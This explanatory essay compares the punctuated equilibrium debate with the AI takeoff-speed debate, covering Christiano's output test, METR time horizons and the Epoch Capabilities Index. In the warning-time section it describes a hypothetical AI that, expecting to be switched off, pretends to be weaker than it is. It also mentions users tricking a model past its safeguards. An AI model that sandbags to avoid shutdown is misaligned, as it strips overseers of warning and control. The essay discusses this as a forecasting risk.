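# What the punctuated equilibrium debate teaches about measuring AI takeoff speed

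## The two debates about the pace of change

In evolutionary biology, punctuated equilibrium is the claim that species mostly stay the same after they appear and that most change happens quickly when new species split off. The paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed it in 1972, arguing against the view that whole species turn slowly and steadily into new ones. Their proposal started a dispute that lasted for decades.

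People who forecast AI have a similar dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or begins to transform the economy. Some expect AI to follow a trend that careful observers could have extended in advance, while others expect the trend to break. In both fields, the evidence is a series of scattered observations, either fossils from successive layers of rock or test results from successive AI models. People can look at the same series and disagree about what a jump in it means. A jump here is any large difference between two successive observations, whatever its cause.

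### Fossils, and the gaps between them

Sand or mud buries shells, and as more sediment settles on top, the layers harden into rock with the oldest at the bottom. To build a fossil series, a paleontologist collects one kind of animal from successive layers, measures a feature such as shell width, and plots the average against the age of the layer. A lineage (a line of ancestors and descendants) then appears as a row of points, and the paleontologist has to infer what happened between them.

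Charles Darwin's theory held that natural selection makes new species out of small differences. This implied that enormous numbers of intermediate forms must once have lived, and that a complete fossil record would contain very many of them, closely spaced. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin asked why the rocks are not full of these forms, and called their absence perhaps the "gravest objection" to his theory. He blamed the extreme imperfection of the geological record and spent a chapter explaining its causes.

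Soft animals leave no fossils. Shells and bones decay on a sea floor where no sediment is settling, and rainwater later dissolves many of those buried in sand or gravel. Waves wear away the deposits on a rising coast, which is how Darwin explained why hundreds of miles of South American shore had no extensive recent beds. A thick, fossil-rich formation can build up in shallow water only while the sea floor sinks at about the rate that sediment fills it. Long gaps in the record separate these periods, and they are easy to miss. In Nova Scotia, Charles Lyell and a colleague had found 1,400 feet of beds with ancient roots at 68 levels. Darwin thought nobody would have suspected so many interruptions without the preserved trees.

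The fossil record may also be thinnest for the periods when change was fastest. Rising land creates new shores and shallows, where Darwin expected new varieties to form, but the sea destroys most of the deposits from those periods. Sinking land preserves fossils but leaves less room for new species. If Darwin was right about this, collecting more fossils from the well-preserved periods would not correct the bias.

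Darwin himself had been misled by a gap in the fossil record. He had studied the barnacles that sit directly on rocks. Because they are so abundant and easy to recognise, he took their absence from older formations as real and concluded that the group had appeared suddenly at the start of the Tertiary, the period after the great chalk deposits. Soon after he published, a paleontologist named Bosquet sent him a drawing of a specimen from the Belgian chalk, which was enough on its own to show that the group had existed before the Tertiary.

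One weakness in Darwin's defence is that he judged the fossil record partly by whether it agreed with his theory. He was candid about this, writing that he would never have suspected how poor the record was if the missing links had not "pressed so hardly on my theory". He did have independent evidence of gaps, from the South American coast and the buried trees. But an incomplete record could explain any gap, so it is hard to test that explanation by looking at gaps.

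### What Eldredge and Gould proposed

More than a century later, Eldredge and Gould, in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), made this their main complaint. They gave the name phyletic gradualism to the picture that, in their view, paleontologists had inherited from Darwin, and they listed its tenets:

- New species arise when an ancestral population transforms into its modified descendants.
- The transformation is even and slow.
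- It involves large numbers, usually the entire ancestral population.
- It occurs over all or a large part of the ancestral species' range.

On this picture, an ideal record would be a long unbroken series of intermediates, and every break must be a flaw in the rock record, so no break can count against the picture. One of their examples was a 1970 study of fossil snails whose author found an apparent leap between two forms and judged a pause in sedimentation the likely reason, without citing evidence from the rocks for a pause. They objected even to the word "break", since it presupposes something continuous to interrupt. The picture also influenced which material people studied. If breaks are artefacts, a series full of them looks like a poor place to study evolution, so nobody studies the cases that could prove the picture wrong.

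Their alternative came from the study of living animals. Most biologists at the time accepted the theory, associated with Ernst Mayr, that speciation (the splitting of one species into two) usually starts when a small population at the edge of the species' range is cut off from the rest. Because the population is small and its surroundings are unfamiliar, it changes fast. Its descendants may later spread back into the old territory.

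A collector working at one cliff in that territory finds the parent species in layer after layer, its measurements varying around an average. Then the new species appears, fully formed, although no sediment is missing. The intermediates lived somewhere else, in a small area and for a short time. This is what Eldredge and Gould meant when they wrote that "many breaks in the fossil record are real". The break accurately records what happened at that cliff, and it involves no leap from parent to offspring.

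Eldredge's trilobites were the clearest case. *Phacops rana* lived in North American seas more than 380 million years ago, and the lenses of its eyes sit in vertical columns. In the rocks of the shallow inland seas, the number of columns drops from 18 to 17 to 15, with no gradual change in between. A gradualist would infer that the change happened gradually during the time missing from the rocks. Eldredge looked instead at the edge of the species' range. In his sample from central New York, which dates from the oldest of the three stages, some animals have 18 columns, some have a partly reduced first column and a few lack that column. The 17-column form then lived on in the eastern sea while the 18-column form lived on inland. The 17-column form reached the inland seas only at the start of the next stage, after the older form had apparently died out there. The inland step from 18 to 17 therefore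 marks the arrival of a form that had evolved earlier and elsewhere. A second variable sample from the east suggested that the drop to 15 happened the same way.

Gould's land snails, from the last 300,000 years on Bermuda, illustrate the opposite mistake. Several subspecies whose adults keep the look of young shells turn up at different levels. If one plots a certain measurement of the shell's opening for three of them in order of age, the averages climb steadily, just as a gradualist would hope. A different measurement spoils the effect, because within two of the subspecies it moves against the overall trend. Gould brought in the shells' colour bands, where each form lived and which layer it came from, and concluded that juvenile-looking forms had split off from the main stock four separate times. A smooth line through them would join cousins as though they were ancestors and descendants.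 (One of the four splits had little support from the shells' shape, and he inferred it from geography and layering.)

Eldredge and Gould used only two cases, chosen because they knew them best. They conceded that there was "little hard evidence to support either view" and that their own picture was as much a preconception as the one they attacked. But their 1972 paper did show that the same column of rock can be interpreted in two ways, and that evidence from outside the column can help to choose between them.

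### Two claims under one name

Stasis means little net change over a long time. Eldredge (2024) says in *Reflections on punctuated equilibria* that he and Gould meant that the last members of a species tend to look very much like the first, not that species stay rigidly unchanged.

Paleontologists had seen plenty of stasis before 1972. After the paper appeared, many of them pointed out that the geological literature was "one vast monument to stasis", according to *happy darwin day* (2012), a post on Skepticblog. Geologists routinely date rocks by the species in them, which works well only if species stay recognisable for a while. For that reason, the hostile web page Peripatus' *Punctuated Equilibrium* calls the observation banal and ridicules the motto "stasis is data", which Gould and Eldredge said in 1993 they had devised.

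The complaint is fair about who noticed stasis first, but it leaves out the change in method. In a 1977 sequel, also titled *Punctuated equilibria*, Gould and Eldredge asked colleagues to treat stasis as data and to record the pattern for every species in an assemblage. Suppose a hundred species lived in one ancient sea and ten of them changed. If researchers write up only those ten, the literature will give a badly wrong idea of how often species change, even if each study is flawless.

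Punctuated equilibrium combines two claims, that stasis dominates and that most change happens at speciation. Either could be true without the other. A species might stay the same for two million years, change quickly without splitting, and then stay the same again. Stasis would dominate its history, but speciation would play no part in the change. Or species might change in a burst when they split and then keep drifting for the rest of their existence.

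The two claims also need different evidence. A paleontologist can test for stasis by following one lineage up through the rocks. Testing the link with speciation requires working out which species descended from which, estimating how much change came with each split, and comparing that with the change within species. Eldredge and Gould expected that collectors would rarely find speciation events in the fossil record, so in 1972 their claim about speciation rested largely on Mayr's account of how speciation works. Later tallies of fossil series partly support the claim about stasis but do not settle the one about speciation.

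Eldredge and Gould also proposed a cause to explain the patterns in both claims. They suggested that a species is a self-stabilising system, and that only a small population in a strange environment is likely to break free of that stability. The blog post *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021) accepts that the pattern may be right but calls the proposed processes "definitively falsified". These two judgements are consistent, since many true patterns have been wrongly explained.

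*Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s* (Dresow, 2025) traces how the theory also grew from a modest application of Mayr's ideas into a proposal, by 1977, to revise evolutionary theory. The new element came mostly from the paleontologist Steven Stanley, who argued in 1975 that long trends arise when some species last longer or split more often than others, so that evolution on the largest scale follows its own rules. Someone who attacked "punctuated equilibrium" in 1980 might have meant the claims about stasis, speciation, self-stabilising species or Stanley's large-scale rules.

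This helps explain the paper's confusing reception. Thomas Schopf, the editor of the 1972 volume, fiercely disliked it, as Eldredge remembers. A reviewer quoted by Dresow thought it would seem new only to earth scientists "who have not read anything in 20 years". By 1980, a Chicago conference on large-scale evolution was widely seen as a referendum on the theory. Popular writers added to the confusion by linking the theory to the Cambrian explosion, when many major animal groups appeared. That was a radiation of many lineages, whereas punctuated equilibrium is about how the origin of a single species looks on a geological timescale.

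### Was phyletic gradualism a caricature?

Many biologists thought that Eldredge and Gould were attacking a view no one held. In *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)*, Theobald (2001) argues this in detail by distinguishing two meanings of "gradual". Darwin meant that each generation differs only a little from the one before, whereas phyletic gradualism holds that evolution happens at a slow and constant rate. A population can change by small steps and still change quickly for a time, then hardly at all.

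Darwin held the first view and, in later editions of the *Origin*, explicitly denied the second. In a passage that Theobald quotes, Darwin doubts that change is continuous and supposes that a form more likely stays "for long periods unaltered" before it changes again. He also thought that new varieties usually start out local and spread only after they have improved, so they seem to appear suddenly in the fossil record. Eldredge and Gould said something close to this about their trilobites.

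The charge holds for Darwin but less well for his successors. Eldredge and Gould quoted textbooks from the 1940s to the 1960s that presented smooth series of fossils as the great achievement of their science, and their fossil snail example shows a working paleontologist attributing gaps to missing sediment by default. Darwin gave several reasons for the gaps, but in 1859 he did say that the explanation lay in the imperfection of the record. Hardly anyone may have believed in a constant rate as a matter of theory, but it is still possible to interpret fossils as if the rate were constant.

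The tenet that the transformation is "even and slow" combines two separate properties, and a process can have either one without the other. Eldredge and Gould knew that their own bursts were gradual in Darwin's sense. In their 1977 paper, they called speciation "geologically instantaneous, even if tolerably continuous in ecological time". A Darwinian and a punctuationist could therefore agree about every generation of a lineage and still disagree about whether to call the change gradual.

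### How fast, how continuous, and why

The AI debate has the same problem with vocabulary. People often conflate three questions about takeoff: how fast it will be, whether it will be continuous, and what will cause it.

Speed is the time between two stated levels, for instance between the first AI system that matches human researchers and one that far exceeds them. Continuity concerns the path between those levels, which a duration such as "eighteen months" does not specify. A takeoff is discontinuous if it contains a jump much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that date (a discontinuity). Acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of change, and it can happen without any jump.

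A takeoff can be both fast and continuous. Suppose a measure of AI ability equals 1 divided by the number of years left until a fixed date. With ten years left, the measure takes five years to double. The next three doublings take two and a half years, fifteen months, and seven and a half months. In under nine and a half years, the measure rises sixteenfold, with most of the rise near the end and no break in the curve. A forecaster who assumed the measure would keep doubling every five years would have expected less than a fourfold rise by then, and might well report a discontinuity.

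The reverse combination is also possible. A score could rise by one point a year for twenty years, gain ten points in a month, and then return to one point a year. The jump is a discontinuity by any reasonable standard, but overall progress is still slow.

For some years writers used "slow takeoff" for the view of the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to transform the economy at an accelerating pace but without a sudden jump. They used "fast takeoff" for the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long expected a sharp break with past trends. The labels misled people, because the transformation Christiano expects may also take only a few years. Writers have therefore shifted towards "continuous" and "discontinuous", which are better terms, though neither specifies a timescale.

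The usual proposed cause of a faster pace is AI that improves AI, where systems do the research that produces better systems, which then do research faster. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect very rapid progress once machines can do this well, but that leaves open whether progress will be smooth until then. If each generation of models speeds up research somewhat more than the last, the pace will climb steadily. If models barely help below some threshold of ability and their help compounds above it, the pace will change abruptly at the threshold. The same cause can therefore produce either shape. Nor does the shape identify the cause, since a bend in a graph looks the same whether AI is doing the research or companies are simply buying more chips.

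Much of the evidence comes from two measures. The evaluation organisation METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

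Disputes about the pace of change can be about the world or about how to measure it. Two forecasters might disagree about whether AI that falls just short of human researchers would be much use in research, and experience can prove one of them wrong. But forecasters who accept the same scores on the same dates can still disagree about whether the result is a jump or a steep stretch of the trend. They may agree on every fact about AI and differ only in the scale, interval or trend line they chose. Most real disputes, about trilobites as well as AI, involve both kinds of disagreement, so we have to work out which parts are about the world and which are about the measurement.

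## How short a change must be to count as sudden

Whether a change counts as sudden depends on what people compare it with. In an interview, Gould said that one species may take thousands of years to branch into two, but he also called the event instantaneous "in geological parlance". Those thousands of years are "a tiny fraction of one percent" of the millions for which a species then stays stable. He readily agreed that the event would seem slow on the scale of a human life.

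### Fifty thousand years as an instant

Suppose, more generously than Gould did, that a speciation event takes 50,000 years and that the new species lasts five million. The event then takes up 1% of the species' existence. If ten metres of sediment settle evenly over those five million years, the event fits into ten centimetres of rock.

An animal that breeds once a year goes through 50,000 generations in 50,000 years, a geological instant. If its shell widens from 20 to 22 millimetres over that period, the average gain per generation is 0.00004 millimetres, too small to detect by measuring parents and offspring. An animal with a 25-year generation still goes through 2,000 generations. According to *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis*, natural selection can replace one form of a gene with another within a few thousand generations or fewer, so a geological instant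 is plenty of time for selection to act.

Several of Gould's critics based their replies on this point. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins used the story of the Israelites, who took forty years to cross about 200 miles of desert. That averages 24 yards a day, but everyone assumes they camped for long periods and then walked to the next camp at an ordinary pace. Dawkins thought that Eldredge and Gould were gradualists themselves, and that they had refuted the evolutionary equivalent of a steady march of 24 yards a day, which no serious Darwinian believed in.

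He also borrowed a calculation from the botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins, who considered a mouse-sized animal under selection for larger size, with an effect too small for any field biologist to measure. Stebbins calculated that the animal's descendants would reach the size of an elephant in about 12,000 generations. At five years a generation, that is 60,000 years, which cannot be distinguished from an instant in many rock sequences.

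Daniel Dennett used a graph in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) to show that whether a change looks sudden depends on the scale of the time axis. Eldredge and Gould drew time running up the page and shape running across it, so a burst of change appeared as a horizontal line. If the time axis is stretched far enough, that line becomes a slope, and the lineage can be seen changing in small steps. Compressing the axis makes any gradualist's slope look like a jump.

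In their 1982 paper, *A Neo-Darwinian Commentary on Macroevolution*, the geneticists Brian Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin used evidence from breeding experiments, field studies, population genetics and geology to examine whether known genetic processes could produce the fossil pattern. According to the post *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis*, they concluded that punctuationists were mostly attacking oversimplified versions of the standard theory, and that some of the special mechanisms proposed were "conspicuously lacking in empirical support". The post was written by a colleague of theirs who took part in the dispute. But he accepts that the pace of evolution may vary widely, because the standard theory already predicts fast change under strong selection and little change under weak selection.

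Gould considered one kind of change that would be sudden on any timescale, because it takes only one generation. In a 1980 paper that the post quotes, he asked why the gill bones of a jawless fish might not have moved forward "in one step" to form the first jaws. The post treats such leaps as part of punctuated equilibrium and accuses Gould of later backing away from them. Theobald replies that Gould never formally tied them to the theory, and quotes the 1977 sequel's statement that punctuated equilibrium "represents no departure from Darwinian mechanisms". Theobald seems right about the theory as Eldredge and Gould first proposed it, since their trilobite and snail examples didn't require leaps. But a reader who met both ideas under Gould's name around 1980 could easily have conflated them.

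Gould replied to the rescaling argument that stasis was the more important finding. Stretching the time axis on Dennett's graph makes every slope steeper by the same factor, so the ratio between slopes doesn't change. Suppose a lineage does nine-tenths of its changing in 1% of its time. During the burst it changes at 90 times its overall average rate, and for the other 99% of the time at about a tenth of that average. The burst is therefore nearly 900 times as fast as the rest, whether time is measured in years or in centuries. The stretched graph shows that the burst was not a sudden leap, but it also lengthens the vertical lines of stasis below and above the burst.

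Counting generations makes stasis more puzzling. If 50,000 generations are ample for a new species to form, then five million generations with little net change need explaining. Ernst Mayr, whose account of speciation Eldredge and Gould had relied on, agreed in 1992 that most evolutionary biologists had not expected stasis to be so frequent. By then, both sides of the debate were trying to explain the same lack of change. The standard explanation is that selection keeps removing individuals with extreme traits. Eldredge and Gould preferred to explain it by limits on the available variation and by interbreeding between populations.

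### Christiano's output test

AI forecasters often defined the speed of takeoff by how long it lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts, which lists these definitions, points out that it is usually unclear what would count as a takeoff. Definitions based on duration are hard to apply without an agreed start and end.

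Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* compares one stretch of growth with another instead. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one. If the four-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is slow in his sense. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the dispute. An economy that doubles in T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

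| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano reasoned that people can usually build a somewhat worse version of a technology somewhat earlier, and that such a version of very powerful AI would still transform the economy. Growth should therefore pass through 19% on its way to 100%, and stay near 19% for some time.

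Christiano's test is a ratio, like Gould's definition, but his ratio is one to four where Gould's was one to hundreds or thousands. As a result, a takeoff can count as slow and still feel very fast. The LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so total output almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though total output grows by 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in successive years if human output stays flat.

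The result reverses if AI output grows faster. If it grows tenfold every year, total output first doubles in the year when AI output rises from an eighth of human output to one and a quarter times human output. Over the four years before that, AI adds only about 12% to the economy. In this simple model, then, the result depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than about threefold a year around the time it overtakes human output.

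### Why Yudkowsky rejects the test

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in a long online chat. Yudkowsky first raised its claim that a slower takeoff means a larger impact sooner. "Sooner" also needs a reference point, and Christiano measured from the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Yudkowsky objected that this date is not fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so the large impact may well come later too, counting from today.

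His main objection was that world output might never show that dangerous AI was approaching. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, without any period of 30% or 3,000% growth. One of his reasons was regulation. If researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and approval takes years, an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing to output. The need for permits would delay an AI that could drive a car safely, but not one able to overpower governments.

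Yudkowsky also denied that a nearly finished technology has nearly the same effect as a finished one, and his best example was a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons sets off the next. Over ten thousand generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value if each neutron produces 0.999 successors on average, but rises about 22,000-fold if each produces 1.001. He remarked that the first reactor did have a predecessor that fell just short of sustaining itself, but it existed only an hour earlier.

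The example shows that a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in its effect. It fits AI research less well, because human researchers keep contributing throughout. A reactor that cannot sustain itself still amplifies neutrons from an outside source. If each neutron produces k successors, with k below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times what the source supplies, or twice the supply at k = 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. If AI research works like this, with human researchers as the outside source, people would see research speed up well before AI could carry on alone. The amount of warning depends on whether k takes years or hours to climb from 0.5 to 1, which we cannot learn from reactor physics.

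Yudkowsky argues more generally, according to Astral Codex Ten, that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time on any measure they cared about. The blog gives the example of an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although researchers can measure it only vaguely. Someone publishes a minor paper about an improved benchmark score in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. A historian who later finds the right scale can correctly draw a steady line through both years, but the line would have helped people at the time only if they already had the scale and knew which point on it mattered.

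Christiano expected competition to produce the intermediate steps. Companies try hard to make AI useful, so if a small change could make a system far more useful, somebody would probably have made that change already. He expected poor coding assistants, then gradually better ones, until they sped up programming a great deal. He applied the same argument to AI that improves itself. If a system could go from ordinary ability to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier system should have been able to do it in a month, and would have got there first.

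He did allow that a hard takeoff was very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day began to. The chance of a hard takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether people use AI systems while they are still only half-good. Yudkowsky expected regulation, reluctance and secrecy to prevent much of that use, while Christiano expected competition to overcome most of these obstacles.

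Both men expected very rapid progress once AI could improve itself well, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen before then. In the chat, Christiano described AI that doubles the speed of AI research, and said the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals keep halving, they never add up to more than twelve months, however many doublings there are. People call this view slow takeoff. Christiano was not certain of it, and gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

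Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on and found very little. Christiano suggested betting that the world economy would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky's view allowed for this, but he said that growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's story than his own. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, where 10% might only make up for a lost year. The bet was also lopsided, because Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended, while Christiano could collect as soon as growth reached 10%.

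### What growth in late 2026 can tell us

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If that pace lasted, output would double in about 16 years. That is faster than the world economy's 25 years, but doubling in four years would require more than four times the US growth rate. Productivity looks even less like a takeoff. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, the low end of its range over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). At that pace, output per hour would take 33 years to double. METR's time horizons, by contrast, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

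AI is changing extraordinarily fast as measured by time horizons, but output per hour shows little that is unusual. Christiano's test counts only output, so it shows no sign yet of the four-year doubling.

The 4.3% is weak evidence, however, because the test is about world output and the United States produces only about a quarter of it. The figure is also an annual rate, which assumes three more quarters like this one, when the economy grew by about 1.1%. According to Axios, the upward revision to 4.3% reflected consumer spending as well as business investment fuelled by the AI build-out. A new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, before its chips have done any useful work, so some of this growth reflects what people expect from AI more than what AI has done.

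Even a perfect measure of world growth would not settle the argument yet, because Christiano's prediction is about the order of two events and neither has happened. Both men expect ordinary growth at first. Christiano's slow takeoff starts from it, and in the online discussion that followed the chat, Yudkowsky described his own scenario as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply. World growth of 3% or 4% is therefore compatible with both views, whereas 10% with AI as the clear cause would favour Christiano.

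### The time people need to notice and respond

Paleontologists can choose the timescale that best suits their question because nobody has to respond to the changes they study. People want to act on AI forecasts, so the most useful comparison is between how long a change takes and how long people need to notice it, decide what to do and do it. For practical purposes, a change is sudden if it is over before they have finished responding.

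The takeoff debate matters to the people in it largely because speed affects whether they can learn from mistakes. In a slow takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten, people can test systems slightly below human level, see what goes wrong and bring governments on board. In a fast one, transformative AI may arrive while experts are still saying it is thirty years away, so any safety method has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of users tricking a language model into ignoring its safeguards. The developer can fix that weakness in the next version. But if the next version might be too powerful to modify safely, the developer has to find every such weakness before releasing it.

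A little arithmetic turns this into a number of months. Suppose an ability doubles every d months, and people recognise the danger when the ability has reached a fraction f of the dangerous level. They then have d × log₂(1/f) months left. If they notice at one-eighth of the dangerous level, three doublings remain. With a doubling every year, that gives them three years. With a doubling every 3.6 months, as for time horizons, it gives them just under eleven months. A developer that can fix a fault in six weeks would find the eleven-month change gradual. It would be sudden for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law. (Nobody has established which time horizon, if any, is dangerous, so the example only shows how the calculation works.)

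People who wait for economic statistics may notice very late. A commenter in the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagined US output doubling in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubling again in seven. The commenter thought a cautious observer would wait until the end of those 22 years to say that the economy might be entering a new era. The example scaled down a historical case from another participant, who had picked 1700 as the time when growth first seemed to be accelerating sharply and had argued that the point of no return had already passed by then. Growth of 4.3% a year, if it lasted, would be close to the pace of the first doubling in the commenter's example.

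Institutions can also notice a change without responding to it quickly. Yudkowsky pointed out in the 2021 chat that everyone had noticed Covid, but governments did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their doses. If he is right that institutions are this slow, even a takeoff lasting several years could be sudden for them. Some responses are quicker, and short warnings still have value. When Yudkowsky doubted that being proved right six months before the end would be worth much, Christiano answered that he cared a lot about those six months.

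The calculation of warning time also assumes that people can see the ability growing. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, which is two doublings away, so people should have a year of warning. But if the AI expected people to switch it off, it could spend that year pretending to be weaker than it was. People would then have no warning, even though its ability grew smoothly.

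## What the vertical axis measures

Dennett stretched the time axis evenly, so the ratios between slopes stayed the same. The vertical axis can be more misleading, because people can stretch it unevenly. If a score goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 in successive years, a plain graph bends sharply upwards, and the last year's gain is eight times the first year's. An equally correct graph of the score's logarithm shows the same gain every year.

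The example of the imaginary AI whose IQ doubles every six months has a related problem. Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) at 15. They could have picked other numbers, so an IQ of 200 is not twice as much of anything as an IQ of 100.

### Darwins and haldanes

Biologists compare rates of change in animals of very different sizes, and a gain of two millimetres means more for a snail than for a whale. In 1949 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a unit that accounts for size, the darwin, which is a change of one in the natural logarithm of a trait per million years. Logarithms turn equal percentages into equal amounts, so a snail and a whale that each grow by 10% over the same period evolve at the same rate in darwins. A later unit, the haldane, is a change of one standard deviation per generation, based on the trait's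 variation within the population.

The shell that widens from 20 to 22 millimetres in 50,000 years changes at 1.9 darwins, which is the natural logarithm of 22/20 (0.095) divided by the time in millions of years (0.05). If shell widths in the population have a standard deviation of one millimetre, the shell has changed by two standard deviations. For an animal that breeds once a year, that took 50,000 generations, so the rate is 0.00004 haldanes. An animal with a 25-year generation would make the same change in 2,000 generations, at 0.001 haldanes. Its rate is 25 times the annual breeder's in haldanes but the same in darwins.

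Haldanes are closer to how selection works, since it acts on the variation present in each generation. Calculating a rate in darwins requires only sizes and dates, which may be all that a fossil series provides, but the result depends on whether the sizes are lengths or volumes. If the same shells were measured by volume, and volume grew as the cube of width, the logarithm would change three times as much and the rate would be 5.7 darwins. The rate in haldanes would hardly differ, because the spread of the volumes would also be about three times as large.

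Neither unit helps researchers choose which trait to measure, a choice that mattered so much for Gould's Bermuda snails. Traits of one lineage often follow different patterns, and one may stay in stasis while another changes. A series of shell widths may therefore be a poor guide to how the rest of the animal changed.

### From human working time to a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures one trait, mostly skill at software work. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

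Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests share trades run much faster takes eight hours. When several people succeed at a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's later suite has 228 tasks. METR had no valid human times for 29% of them, so it used an expert's estimate.

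Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail (a choice that can itself create jumps). To these results it fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, while h and β are numbers fitted to each model's results. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is therefore 50%, and h is the model's time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h at two hours and β at 1 should pass 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks.

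A 50% chance of passing two-hour tasks could mean that a model always passes half of them or that it passes each one half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a mix of the two. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The hours describe a task's difficulty for a person who is new to the project, not how long a model can work unattended. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

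The fit does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the exponential growth on METR's graph is therefore a finding and not something built into the method.

### How the ECI joins different tests together

Most benchmarks are useful only for a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method that Epoch AI uses to join them into one long series. They assume that

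score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose α is 1 and two models score 27% and 88%. Since σ(−1) is 27% and σ(2) is 88%, the weaker model is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the stronger model is two units above it. They are three units apart. If α were 3, the same scores would put them only one unit apart.

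Now suppose the stronger model takes a harder benchmark, also with α at 1, and scores 27%. The harder benchmark is then one unit above that model, and so three units above the easier benchmark. A newer model that scores 88% on the harder benchmark is five units above the easier benchmark, which it never took. Real scores don't agree this neatly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the values of C, D and α that best fitted 1,324 scores overall, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

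The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding ten to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. In the original paper, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes the numbers but not whether one gap is twice as large as another.

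The two measures come from different tests but are closely related. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and it explained 85% of the variation. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line in ECI scores and an exponential curve in hours.

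### One upgrade on three scales

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later. METR's Ajeya Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's scores for the same two models are 150.0 and 155.0. The oldest model on METR's graph, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds.

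| Scale | Progress up to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of time horizon, since GPT-2 | 5 | 7 |
| Doublings of time horizon, since GPT-2 | 13 | 1.3 |
| ECI points, since GPT-4 (March 2023) | 24 | 5 |

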